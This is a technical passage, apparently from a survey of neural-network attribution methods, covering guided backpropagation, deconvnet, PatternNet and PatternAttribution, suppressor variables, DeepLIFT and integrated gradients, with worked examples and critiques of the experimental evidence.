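where yj is the j-th small patch of the image, wi is the i-th filter, and Vijk is the weight that connects filter i at patch j to class k. All the weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. In the backward pass, guided backpropagation assigns to patch j the sum

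Σi max(0, Vijk) · [wi · yj > 0] · wi,

where the square bracket is the gate, equal to 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The filters point in random directions, and the gate keeps only those that have a positive dot product with the patch. When these are added up, their sideways components cancel, leaving a vector that points along the patch. With enough filters, the sum is close to the number of filters times the product of two averages. The average of max(0, V) is c/√(2π), and the average of the gated filters is c/√(2π) times the patch scaled to length 1. Guided backpropagation therefore returns every patch in its place, and together the patches make up the image. The class k enters only through V, which contributes only the average of max(0, V), and this is the same for every class.

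If either average is zero, there is no picture:

| Method | Average of the signal from above | Average of the filters it multiplies | Resulting map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | along the patch | noise |
| Deconvnet, no pooling | positive | 0 | noise |
| Guided backpropagation | positive | along the patch | the image |

The gradient fails because positive and negative signals cancel. Deconvnet fails because it lacks the forward gate, so filters pointing toward the patch cancel those pointing away from it. Guided backpropagation recovers the image only if all patches have the same length before scaling. Otherwise, it recovers faint patches as strongly as vivid ones.

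Deconvnet lacks the forward gate, but max-pooling has nearly the same effect. It returns the signal only to the unit that produced the largest value in each pooling window, and that unit is usually active because the largest value is usually positive. Deconvnet then behaves like guided backpropagation. The match is imperfect because a window can contain no active unit or several, and Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the odd textures in deconvnet's maps. Their account also explains why deconvnet failed on the classifier without pooling. When Springenberg and colleagues added max-pooling to that network after training, deconvnet worked only if it used the recorded positions of the maxima, while guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without them.

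Local connections matter because they keep the patches small. The number of filters needed for an average error of ε grows roughly as p/ε², where p is the number of values in a patch. A 3 × 3 patch in three colors has 27 values, so a few thousand filters are enough for an error of 0.1. In a fully connected layer, the patch is the whole image. A 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 values, so by the same formula the layer would need about 15 million units for the same error.

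Nie and colleagues confirmed these predictions on untrained networks. In a convolutional network with 256 filters, guided backpropagation reproduced a photograph of a cat, while deconvnet and the gradient gave noise. Adding max-pooling made deconvnet's map recognizable too. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods gave noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, guided backpropagation gave a worse picture than in a convolutional network with only 64 filters.

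### From random to trained networks

For deeper random networks, Nie and colleagues show that the signal reaching the first layer is still approximately normal with mean zero, so the argument carries over. Trained networks are harder to analyze because their filters do not point in all directions. First-layer filters mostly detect edges, so a patch of plain sky activates few of them and is missing from the reconstruction. Later layers remove further patches. The map therefore recovers only part of the image and looks like a drawing of the object's outlines.

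The argument that this filtering is the same for every class is weaker. Nie and colleagues observed that in VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, the weights entering two units of the first fully connected layer have almost the same histogram. They concluded that both units would produce nearly the same map, so classes could differ only in the proportions in which they mix these near-identical maps. But two units can have the same histogram and still draw on quite different parts of the layer below, so for trained networks the claim depends on experiments.

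Those experiments mostly support it. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues computed maps for two random classes and measured the distance between them. In VGG-16, both trained and untrained, the distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvnet. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the other two hardly changed. In a third test, they loaded trained weights only up to the last block of convolutional layers and left the later layers random. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same map as in the fully trained network.

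The distances show that the gradient depends on the chosen class, but not that it marks the right pixels for that class, because two maps of noise, like those from the untrained network, are also far apart. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the gradient less favorably in *Salient deconvolutional networks*. They kept the gates and pooling positions from one image fixed and started the backward pass from the most active unit, from a random other unit, and from a random mixture of all units. The resulting pictures barely differed for the gradient, deconvnet or guided backpropagation, especially for deep layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the gradient and guided backpropagation highlight whatever object is in the foreground, regardless of the selected class. Both findings can hold if the individual pixel values of a gradient map change with the class while the region with large values stays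 where it is.

Researchers disagree about whether RectGrad behaves like the other two methods. Kim and colleagues argue that the theory does not apply to it, because the product of activation and signal is not normally distributed. They repeated the test with altered images on the classifier Inception-v4 and found that RectGrad's maps often changed substantially. But altering an image also changes which units are active, so a map can change even if it does not depend on the class being explained. Sixt and colleagues ran RectGrad at the 98th percentile, the setting its inventors recommend, and found that its maps, like those of the other two methods, do not depend on the weights of the later layers.

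The weights also don't need to be normally distributed. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) prove a similar recovery result for guided backpropagation and RectGrad in a network with one hidden layer, assuming only that the random weight vectors point equally often in every direction. RectGrad's threshold depends on a filter only through its match with the patch, so the filters' components perpendicular to the patch still cancel. In VGG-16, weights drawn uniformly from a ring gave maps about as similar to the input as normally distributed weights did. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which favor some directions, gave clearly less similar maps. The maps were also less similar to the input in the trained network than in the random one.

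The proofs cover random convolutional ReLU networks with many filters per layer, and they apply to deconvnet only if the network has max-pooling. Experiments provide good support for trained VGG-16. In ResNet-50, Nie and colleagues saw broadly the same behavior along with a grid-like texture, which they suspect comes from the network's skip connections. The argument does not cover fully connected networks of realistic width, so guided backpropagation's noisy maps there do not come from reconstructing the input.

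### Why sharp images persuaded people

A gradient map usually looks like scattered dots, while a guided backpropagation map shows recognizable features such as a bird's beak or a dog's eyes. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) interpreted this sharpness as information about the classifier. They applied guided backpropagation to two photographs in four networks, from AlexNet with an error rate of 41.8% to ResNet-101 with 23.4%, and found that the more accurate networks had more sharply focused maps. The theory of Nie and colleagues suggests another explanation, because the size and number of the filters also affect how well a map reproduces the image, and AlexNet's first filters are unusually large.

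Guided backpropagation produces much clearer maps than the gradient, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found them no more useful for locating objects. They gave the maps to a program that separates objects from their background, and compared the results with human outlines for 4,276 images. With AlexNet, the overlap was 57.1% for the gradient, 55.6% for guided backpropagation and 48.3% for deconvnet. A blurred spot in the middle of every image, which ignores the network, reached 46.3%. The segmentation program seems to work better with diffuse maps than with sharp outlines, which may have lowered guided backpropagation's score.

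Tests also seemed to confirm the maps. Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image with a gray square and found that a unit's activity fell most when the square hid the region shown by deconvnet. Zheng and colleagues point out that an image reconstruction would also pass such a test, because it is strongest where many active units respond, and hiding those pixels disrupts the network whatever class it predicted.

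Zeiler and Fergus also used deconvnet successfully to find flaws in the first two layers of a leading classifier. They improved its accuracy by reducing the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and applying them at more closely spaced positions. Finding such flaws requires only a picture of the patterns that excite a unit in a low layer, not an explanation of a decision. Zeiler and Fergus also chose the nine images that most excited each group of units, so the images were already representative before the backward pass, as Mahendran and Vedaldi note.

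Zheng and colleagues argue only that the maps show the information that remains after the network's filtering. The trained network removes some background that a simple edge detector would keep, so the map depends at least partly on the network. It can show what the convolutional layers respond to in a photograph of a cat and a dog, but it is poor evidence of why the network classified the photograph as "cat".

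### Activations other than the ReLU

All three rules rely on the ReLU's slope being either 0 or 1 and its output never being negative. If the slope can take other values, deconvnet has no unique definition. Zeiler and Fergus apply the activation function to the backward signal R, which gives f(R), while Springenberg and colleagues describe the rule as multiplying R by a slope computed from R, which gives R · f′(R). Both equal max(0, R) for a ReLU, but for tanh and a signal of 2, f(R) is 0.96 and R · f′(R) is 0.14.

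Guided backpropagation extends more easily to other activations. One can set negative signals to zero and multiply the rest by the activation's true slope, giving max(0, R) · f′(z). For sigmoid and tanh, the result is still small wherever the function levels off, so saturation remains a problem. SiLU has a negative slope when z is below about −1.28, so a positive signal becomes negative as it passes back through such a unit, and the rule separates helpful from harmful units less cleanly. Negative signals were originally blocked because forward activations are never negative, which isn't true of tanh or SiLU.

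Kim and colleagues state that RectGrad's thresholding works with any activation function, but they tested it only in ReLU networks. The formula can be computed for others, but with SiLU a unit can have an activation of −0.2 and a signal of −3. Their product is 0.6, so RectGrad may pass a negative signal that guided backpropagation would block, and the two methods no longer coincide at τ = 0. Zheng and colleagues' proof that these rules bring the map closer to the input also assumes non-negative activations, so it is unknown whether the maps would still resemble the image in a network with GELU or SiLU.

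## PatternNet and PatternAttribution (Kindermans et al., 2017)

PatternNet and PatternAttribution keep the ReLU gate of the ordinary gradient but change the weights. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) argue that a gradient shows how a network extracts information from its input, which can differ greatly from where in the input that information lies. They developed the two methods to address this problem, which is unrelated to zero gradients and appears even in a linear model with two inputs.

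### Filter, pattern and distractor

Suppose that the inputs are x1 = y + ε and x2 = ε, where y is the quantity to predict and ε is noise that affects both inputs equally. As a vector, the input is

x = y · (1, 0) + ε · (1, 1).

Kindermans and colleagues call the first term the signal and the second the distractor. A linear model can recover y exactly by subtracting x2 from x1, so its weights are (1, −1). They call this weight vector the filter because it removes the distractor. The pattern is (1, 0), the direction in which the data move when y changes.

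If y = 0.5 and ε = 2, the input is (2.5, 2) and the output is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The signal in this input is (0.5, 0). But the gradient is (1, −1), which suggests that both inputs matter equally, and gradient times input is (2.5, −2). Both methods give a large score to x2, which contains only noise. Deconvnet and guided backpropagation also return (1, −1), because a linear model has no ReLUs for their rules to act on.

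The distractor largely determines the direction of the filter. If the distractor pointed along (1, 2), the filter would have to be (1, −0.5), although the signal had not changed. If the signal moved to the second input and the distractor stayed at (1, 1), the filter would be (−1, 1), which is the old filter with its sign reversed. One therefore cannot determine the pattern from the weights alone and has to estimate it from data. If the noise is instead independent and equally strong in every input, no choice of weights can cancel it, and the best filter points along the pattern.

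### Estimating the pattern

For a linear neuron with output y = w · x, Kindermans and colleagues assume that the signal is a fixed direction a multiplied by the output. The estimated distractor is what remains, x − a · y. It should contain no information about y, so they require its covariance with y to be zero:

cov[x − a · y, y] = cov[x, y] − a · var(y) = 0, and therefore a = cov[x, y] / var(y).

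Each entry of a is the average change in one input when the output rises by 1. In the example, if ε is independent of y, cov[x1, y] equals var(y) and cov[x2, y] is zero, so the formula gives (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues introduced the same formula in 2014 for interpreting linear models of brain activity.

Kindermans and colleagues describe earlier methods as making other assumptions about the signal. Gradient times input treats the whole input as signal, while deconvnet and guided backpropagation implicitly assume that the signal lies along the filter. Multiplying the assumed signal by the weights gives an attribution:

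| Assumed signal | Signal in the input (2.5, 2) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| The whole input | (2.5, 2) | (2.5, −2) |
| Along the filter | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Along the pattern | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

All three attributions add up to the output of 0.5, so conservation cannot decide between them. Only the data show that x2 deserves nothing.

A ReLU complicates the estimate. From here on, y is the weighted sum entering the ReLU. The gate discards everything when y is negative, so training only has to make the weights cancel the distractor for inputs with positive y. The signal may therefore point in different directions on either side of zero, and Kindermans and colleagues estimate one pattern for each regime:

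signal = a₊ · y if y > 0, and a₋ · y otherwise.

They split the covariance of x and y into a part from each regime and match the parts separately. With E₊ for an average over the inputs with positive y and E for an average over all inputs, the result is

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x] E[y]) / (w · (E₊[xy] − E₊[x] E[y])).

The formula for a₋ uses averages over the other inputs. The denominator only scales the pattern so that w · a₊ = 1.

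The split matters, for example, for a neuron with weights (1, −1) and inputs x1 = max(0, y) + ε and x2 = max(0, −y) + ε, where y and ε are independent and symmetric around zero. When the neuron is on, y affects only x1, and when it is off, y affects only x2. The two-regime formulas give a₊ = (1, 0) and a₋ = (0, −1). The single linear pattern is their average, (0.5, −0.5), which is wrong in both regimes.

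### The backward passes

Once the patterns are known, both methods use the earlier formula for the gradient of a ReLU network, with other matrices in place of the weights:

PatternNet = A1ᵀM1 · A2ᵀM2 · ... · AnᵀMn · vk

PatternAttribution = (W1 ⊙ A1)ᵀM1 · (W2 ⊙ A2)ᵀM2 · ... · (Wn ⊙ An)ᵀMn · vk.

Al contains the patterns of layer l, arranged like the weights, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The gates Ml are the same as for the gradient. PatternAttribution starts from the class score instead of 1, which only rescales the map. In *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, Alber (2019) implements PatternNet as a gradient pass with the weights replaced by patterns, and turns it into PatternAttribution by changing one function to return weights times patterns.

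PatternNet estimates the signal, so its result is an image in the colors of the input. PatternAttribution estimates how much each part of that signal contributed to the output, and its result is a heat map.

The product w ⊙ a₊ comes from deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation. That method divides a neuron's relevance r among its inputs as

r · w ⊙ (x − x0) / (w · x),

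where x0 is a reference point at which the weighted sum is zero. There are infinitely many such points, and each gives a different attribution. PatternAttribution uses the estimated distractor, x0 = x − a₊(w · x). Substituting this into the formula cancels w · x and leaves r · w ⊙ a₊.

### Closed gates and the negative regime

Kindermans and colleagues state that an inactive ReLU stops relevance from being redistributed, just as it stops the gradient. In Networks A and B at (1, 1), the only ReLU is off, so both methods return (0, 0) whatever the patterns are. As with the gradient, this is right for Network B but violates conservation in Network A.

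The other version of Network A's function, y = (i1 + i2) − ReLU(i1 + i2 − 1), has an open gate at (1, 1). Suppose the data contain (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) equally often. The output's pattern over i1, i2 and the hidden unit is then (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). Multiplying by the weights (1, 1, −1) gives 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, and the hidden unit passes half of its −1/3 to each input. Each input therefore receives 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2, which is the ideal attribution. PatternAttribution violates implementation invariance because it gives this attribution for one network and zero for another that computes the same function.

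The pattern a₋ describes the signal correctly for inputs that switch the neuron off. In the two-regime example, subtracting a₋ · y from such an input leaves (ε, ε), which is pure noise. Without a₋, the remainder would be (ε, ε − y), and the difference between its two entries would reveal that the neuron was off. This matters when measuring how good the estimated signal is, but not in the backward pass, where the closed gate multiplies a₋ by zero.

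PatternNet is nevertheless sometimes wrongly described as passing a signal through flat regions. The mistake may come from misreading a pattern for inactive neurons as a rule for closed ReLUs, or from the method's usual grouping with deconvnet and guided backpropagation, which do change the rule at the ReLU. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding et al., 2021), for example, introduces all of these as modified backpropagation methods that treat nonlinearities differently, but then correctly describes PatternNet as similar to the gradient, with patterns in place of weights.

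### Experiments on VGG-16

Kindermans and colleagues tested their estimates on a trained VGG-16 classifier with ImageNet photographs. They first measured the quality of the signal estimate S(x) at individual neurons:

ρ(S) = 1 − max over v of corr(w · x, v · (x − S(x))).

The measure ρ is one minus the highest correlation between the neuron's output and any weighted sum of what remains after the estimated signal is subtracted from the input. If the estimate captured all of the signal, nothing in the remainder correlates with the output and ρ is 1. In the linear example, assuming that the signal lies along the filter leaves y/2 + ε in both inputs. If y and ε have the same variance, the correlation of this remainder with y is 0.45, so ρ is 0.55. Using the pattern instead leaves only ε, so ρ is 1.

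Kindermans et al. fitted the patterns on the first half of the training images, fitted v on the second half, and calculated ρ on the 50,000 validation images. Random directions removed almost none of the correlation. The filter removed some in the first layer but much less in higher layers, and overall it did little better than random directions. The linear and two-regime patterns both did far better. They were about equally good in all but one convolutional layer, and the two-regime pattern was best in the fully connected layers.

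The patterns score high partly because the formula for a sets to zero the same covariance that ρ measures, so their scores mainly show that the patterns generalize to new images. The filter's low scores are more informative, since they suggest that most neurons in VGG-16 do have distractors to cancel. ρ cannot penalize treating the whole input as signal, because that leaves no remainder to measure. Kindermans and colleagues left that option out of this test.

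Their second experiment tested whole attribution maps. They divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and ranked the patches by total attribution. They then replaced an increasing number of the top patches, from 1 to 100, with each patch's average color and recorded the probability of the originally predicted class. Replacing 100 patches affects about 16% of the image. A better map should make the probability fall faster. The two-regime pattern made it fall fastest, by a large margin. Treating the whole input as signal came next, followed closely by the filter, then the linear pattern and finally a random order.

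The linear pattern's poor result is surprising because it scored clearly higher than the filter on ρ. Good signal estimates at individual neurons evidently do not guarantee a good map. The fully connected layers may be responsible, since the linear pattern left considerable correlation there and the backward pass goes through them first, so their errors affect every layer below. The patch test compared PatternAttribution with gradient times input, which is equivalent to the whole-input assumption in a ReLU network, but not with guided backpropagation or integrated gradients.

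Kindermans and colleagues also show that PatternNet's pictures look close to the original photographs, and take this as further support. This is weak evidence, given what Nie and colleagues found about guided backpropagation. Sixt and colleagues later found that the pattern matrices collapse toward a single direction when multiplied together.

### Layers, data and independent neurons

The analysis covers only linear neurons, optionally followed by a ReLU, max-pooling or softmax. VGG-16 uses only these components. Alber notes that later image classifiers such as ResNet50 and DenseNet add batch normalization and layers that merge several paths, which may need their own backward rules. Smooth activations weaken the argument for splitting the data at zero, because a GELU or SiLU unit still has a nonzero output when its input is slightly negative. Attention layers are a more basic obstacle because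 their weights change with the input, so there is no fixed filter whose pattern one could estimate.

The patterns also have to come from data that represent the network's normal inputs. For VGG-16, fitting them took three to four hours on four GPUs, compared with several days for training the network. Measuring ρ took about another 24 hours per estimator. After that, each explanation takes no more computation than a gradient. But the patterns are specific to one network and one dataset. Adding a constant to every input would not change the linear pattern, because covariance ignores constants, but a change in how the inputs vary together would. Two people who explain the same prediction of the same network can therefore get different maps if they fitted the patterns on different data.

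Finally, both methods estimate each neuron's pattern separately and add up the results, which can fail even without ReLUs. The function y = x1 − x2 from the linear example can also be computed in two layers, with h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x2 and y = h1 − 2h2. The output's pattern over the hidden units is (1, 0), because h2 contains only noise. If y and ε have the same variance, h1 = y + 2ε is mostly noise, and because x2 varies with that noise, the pattern of h1 over the inputs is (0.6, 0.4). PatternNet and PatternAttribution then both give x1 60% of the credit and x2 40%, although x2 should get none. The methods are therefore guaranteed to be correct for linear models only when there is a single layer, because in a deeper network each layer can bring back distractors that a later layer cancels.

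### Tests with suppressor variables

Statisticians call an input such as x2 a suppressor variable. It has no association with the target by itself, but a model can use it to remove noise from another input. In a medical example from Wilming and colleagues, a blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct the marker. A doctor who sees a high score for sex might wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

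A suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative input. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives cases in which the suppressor's weight is more than twice as large, and proves for a two-input linear problem that the linear pattern assigns the suppressor a value of zero.

Wilming and colleagues tested this on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. The signal was two blobs on the left, and the distractor was one blob in the upper left corner and one in the upper right, so any score for the right half was a mistake. They trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets and measured how well each method ranked signal pixels above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a strong signal, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1. LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, stayed near 0.6, and relevance propagation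 was in between.

The maps for single images closely matched the average map and barely resembled the images they were supposed to explain. Wilming and colleagues conclude that the training data's overall statistics dominate these maps. A linear model has no gates that could change from one image to the next, so PatternNet's map is necessarily the same pattern for every image, apart from its scale and sign. Such a map scores well on the benchmark because the benchmark's signal is always in the same place.

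Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to nonlinear problems. Their images contain a T-shaped or L-shaped figure on a noisy background. In some versions, the noise of neighboring pixels is correlated, so background pixels can act as suppressors. PatternNet and PatternAttribution again did well on the linear task but worse on most nonlinear ones. They did particularly badly when the figures moved and rotated, because a pattern is an average over the data, and averaging a moving figure blurs it in a fully connected network. A simple edge detector that ignores the classifier beat nearly every method on this task when the noise was correlated.

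The exception was a task in which each image contains both figures and the class depends on whether they have the same sign or opposite signs. PatternNet and PatternAttribution performed best on this task. Clark and colleagues suggest that the patterns contain both figures, which is correct when both are always present in fixed positions. They left out these methods' results for convolutional networks on this task because the networks did not train reliably.

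The two-figure task also exposes a weakness in the definition behind these benchmarks. Wilming and colleagues require an important feature to have a statistical association with the target on its own. But in this task, each figure is equally likely to be positive or negative in both classes, so no single pixel has such an association, and *XAI-TRIS* has to count the figures as important by construction. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes more generally that interactions between features can create information that no feature has by itself. The definition also excludes suppressors, but a developer who wants to know which inputs affect a model's output should be told about them, since changing x2 in the linear example changes the prediction. Wilming and colleagues accept this use but argue that one still has to take the data into account. A low score for x2 is correct for locating the signal but wrong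 for identifying what the model uses.

### Later alternatives

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, keep the pattern but drop the modified backward pass. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model around the input being explained and estimates that model's pattern from nearby training data. It works with any architecture. In one example, the inputs are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, and the class depends on the sign of s1 · s2. The function (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3) equals this product. At the input (3, 0, 1) its gradient is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor x3 scores as much as x1. The local pattern is proportional to (1, 2, 0).

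PatternLocal beat the other methods in their tests on the *XAI-TRIS* data, but it needs enough training examples near the input. The calculation above uses covariances from the whole dataset, whereas in a very small round neighborhood the inputs vary almost independently, so the pattern would point along the gradient again and x3 would regain its score. The neighborhood therefore has to be small enough to capture the model's local behavior but large enough to show how the inputs vary together.

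Another option is to remove the correlations before training. If all inputs are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the linear pattern reduces to a = w / (w · w), which points in the same direction as the filter w. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, applied five decorrelating transformations to small *XAI-TRIS* images and tested 16 attribution methods. Averaged over all methods and tasks, the best three transformations nearly restored the performance seen with uncorrelated noise, but the improvement varied considerably between methods and architectures. This approach requires training a new model, so it cannot explain an existing one.

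But suppressors may not be the main problem with photographs. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added a translucent watermark to pictures of cats and dogs. In one training set, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the class. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it could act only as a suppressor. A third set had no watermarks. Five attribution methods, including deconvnet and integrated gradients, highlighted the watermark in test images regardless of which set the classifier was trained on. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the watermark's attribution score, while the training set explained at most 3%. The researchers did not test PatternNet, so whether patterns learned from data would reduce this effect is unknown.

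### Brain signals and internal representations

The pattern formula came from brain imaging, where suppressors are common because each sensor picks up a mixture of sources. Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*, used both methods on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They recorded 88 young people, 40 of them autistic, looking at photographs of happy, sad, angry and fearful faces. A convolutional network identified each face's emotion from the EEG with 93% accuracy for the autistic participants and 86% for the others.

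Mayor-Torres and colleagues tested the attributions by removing the highest-scoring parts of the recordings and retraining the network. Removing the parts chosen by PatternNet did not lower accuracy significantly more than removing random points. It did lower accuracy significantly more than a second baseline, which removed short stretches of the recording, but only when they removed at least 70% of the data. PatternAttribution did worse than this second baseline when they removed half. They recommend first trying a simpler method that averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the input. Their network is a poor match for the theory because it has normalization layers and a fully connected layer of 1,024 sigmoid units. They also decorrelated the recordings before training, which should bring patterns and filters closer together and leave less for PatternNet to correct.

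*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies the same distinction to concepts that a neural network represents as directions in its activations. The filter is the direction that best detects a concept, and the pattern is the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes. Removing the filter direction disables one detector, while removing the pattern direction removes the linear information about the concept. In sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features, the encoder acts as a filter and the decoder as a pattern.

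## DeepLIFT and integrated gradients

PatternNet does not change the gates, so a closed ReLU still blocks its signal. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures), by Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on both the reference input and the actual input, and replaces the slope of each activation function with a finite difference between the two runs. This difference can be large even where the slope is zero. Integrated gradients keep the true gradient but average it over many points between the reference and the input. Both methods give the obvious answer for the saturated Network A, and they are the same method in shallow networks.

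### Multipliers and the Rescale rule

Let Δx be the difference between a unit's activation on the actual input and on the reference input. DeepLIFT gives each input xi a contribution to the output y, and requires these contributions to add up to Δy. The multiplier is the contribution per unit of change,

m(x → y) = contribution of x to y / Δx.

It plays the role of a derivative, but over a finite step. Multipliers combine across a layer of hidden units h1, h2, ... as derivatives do:

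m(xi → y) = Σj m(xi → hj) · m(hj → y).

If the contributions to each hidden unit add up to that unit's change, then under this chain rule the sum of m(xi → y) · Δxi over all inputs equals Σj m(hj → y) · Δhj, which is Δy. Given a rule for each kind of layer, one backward pass computes all the scores.

The Linear rule covers weighted sums. If z = Σ wi xi + b, then Δz = Σ wi Δxi, so the multiplier of each input is its weight. The bias b cancels in the subtraction and never receives a score, unlike in FullGrad. The Rescale rule covers activation functions. An activation has only one input, which must be responsible for the whole change in its output, so

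m = (f(z) − f(z0)) / (z − z0),

where z0 is the value of z at the reference. When z is very close to z0, the division becomes unstable and DeepLIFT uses the ordinary slope.

In Network A, the ReLU's input falls from 1 at (0, 0) to −1 at (1, 1), and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore (−1)/(−2) = 0.5, whereas the gradient uses 0 at (1, 1). The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so each input has a multiplier of (−1) · 0.5 · (−1) = 0.5. Each input changes by 1 and so scores 0.5, and the scores sum to 1, as conservation requires.

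Finite differences also remove jumps in the attribution scores. For y = ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input gives x a score of 0 just below x = 10 and about 10 just above it, although the output barely changes. With a reference of 0, the Rescale rule gives x a score equal to the output, which rises continuously from 0.

Ancona and colleagues proved that the Rescale rule is ordinary backpropagation with f′(z) replaced by the finite difference, followed by multiplication by the change in the input. A programmer can therefore implement it in existing software by overriding only the gradient of the activation functions.

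When the output saturates, conservation can lower an input's score even though that input has not changed. Suppose the output is the sigmoid σ(x1 + x2) and the reference is (0, 0). At (100, 0), x1 scores 0.5. At (100, 100), the output is practically the same, so each input scores only 0.25. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore compute contributions to the value entering the final sigmoid or softmax. For a softmax, they also subtract each input's average contribution over all classes, because raising every class score equally does not change the probabilities.

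### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues define the integrated gradient of feature i, for input x and reference r, as

(xi − ri) · ∫ ∂F(r + α(x − r))/∂xi dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

The integrated gradients score for a feature is the average gradient of the network's output F with respect to that feature along the straight line from the reference r to the input x, times the change in the feature. The scores add up to F(x) − F(r) by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

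For Network A, the line consists of the points (α, α), where the ReLU receives 1 − 2α. The ReLU is on for the first half of the line, where the gradient is (1, 1), and off for the second half, where the gradient is (0, 0). The average gradient is 0.5 for each input, the same as DeepLIFT's score.

As z moves steadily from z0 to its final value, the average slope of f equals the finite difference in the Rescale rule. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients therefore agree if every path from the input to the output passes through just one activation. In deeper networks they can differ, because DeepLIFT multiplies the average slopes of successive layers, whereas integrated gradients average the product of the slopes.

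Ancona and colleagues measured how much this matters with a test they call Sensitivity-n. They removed random sets of n features from an input and calculated the correlation between the summed scores of the removed features and the change in the output. They used 100 sets of each size for about a thousand inputs per dataset. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients performed almost identically on feedforward networks for digits, small photographs and ImageNet, so they recommend DeepLIFT as a faster approximation of integrated gradients. Scores from removing one feature at a time better predicted the effect of removing small sets, while DeepLIFT and integrated gradients did better on large sets. No method can predict the effect for sets of every size unless the model is linear, because one number per feature cannot represent interactions.

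DeepLIFT needs less computation than integrated gradients because it takes only one backward pass. For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 gradient evaluations to approximate the integral to within 5%, and up to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise checking that the scores add up to the change in output, and evaluating the gradient at more points if they don't. This check would detect all-zero maps like those Hao obtained for the bracket network.

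Integrated gradients need no layer-specific rules. The same procedure worked for image classifiers, an LSTM translator and a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein. In one version of the molecule network, several atoms received identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers traced this to a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

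### When the whole path is flat

Network B's ReLU stays off along the whole line, so integrated gradients give (0, 0). DeepLIFT does too, because the Rescale multiplier is 0/2 = 0.

Pramanik and colleagues regard such zeros as a failure of both integrated gradients and the plain gradient. In their example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2), the input is (0, 0) and the reference is (−1, −1), so the function is flat along the whole line between them. They say smooth activations cause a milder version of the problem, because the gradients along the whole path can be tiny.

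Their example shows that integrated gradients do not detect what lies beyond the input. But the zeros are correct as shares of the output. The two features play identical roles, yet by conservation, any nonzero score for one would require an opposite score for the other.

HETA, the method that Pramanik and colleagues propose, would not fix the example either. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates how much of the model's attention flows from that token to the prediction. It multiplies this estimate by a weighted sum of the curvature of the predicted token's log-probability, taken from second derivatives, and the change in the model's predictions when the token is masked. In a flat ReLU region, all second derivatives are zero, and in Network B, setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 0, so both terms of the sum would be zero, and so would the score.

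With smooth activations, the curvature is not exactly zero, but it may be no easier to detect than the slope. For softplus, log(1 + e^z), the slope is σ(z) and the curvature is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is always smaller.

HETA nevertheless scored far above integrated gradients in tests on language models. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, HETA scored 10.3 and integrated gradients 1.87 on a measure of how strongly predictions shift when the input is perturbed according to the attribution scores. Some of this advantage is expected because HETA already measures the effect of masking each token. In another test, Pramanik and colleagues joined a story passage to a science passage that answers a question, then subtracted the story's attribution from the science passage's. They report 4.80 for HETA and −0.34 for integrated gradients. HETA's scores are never negative and the researchers scale them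 to add up to 1, so by their definition the difference could not exceed 1, and it is unclear what 4.80 means. Neither test isolates flat regions, so the results do not show that flat paths cause integrated gradients' lower scores.

### RevealCancel

The Rescale rule treats everything that enters an activation as one lump. This can hide inputs that cancel each other. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with the smaller of two numbers, computed as

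min(i1, i2) = i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2).

With the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0), the ReLU receives −2 at the input and 0 at the reference. It outputs 0 both times, so its Rescale multiplier is 0. Only the direct path from i1 contributes, and the scores are (1, 0). Integrated gradients give the same scores, because i1 is the smaller number along the whole line from the reference to the input and the gradient there is (1, 0). Yet setting either input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

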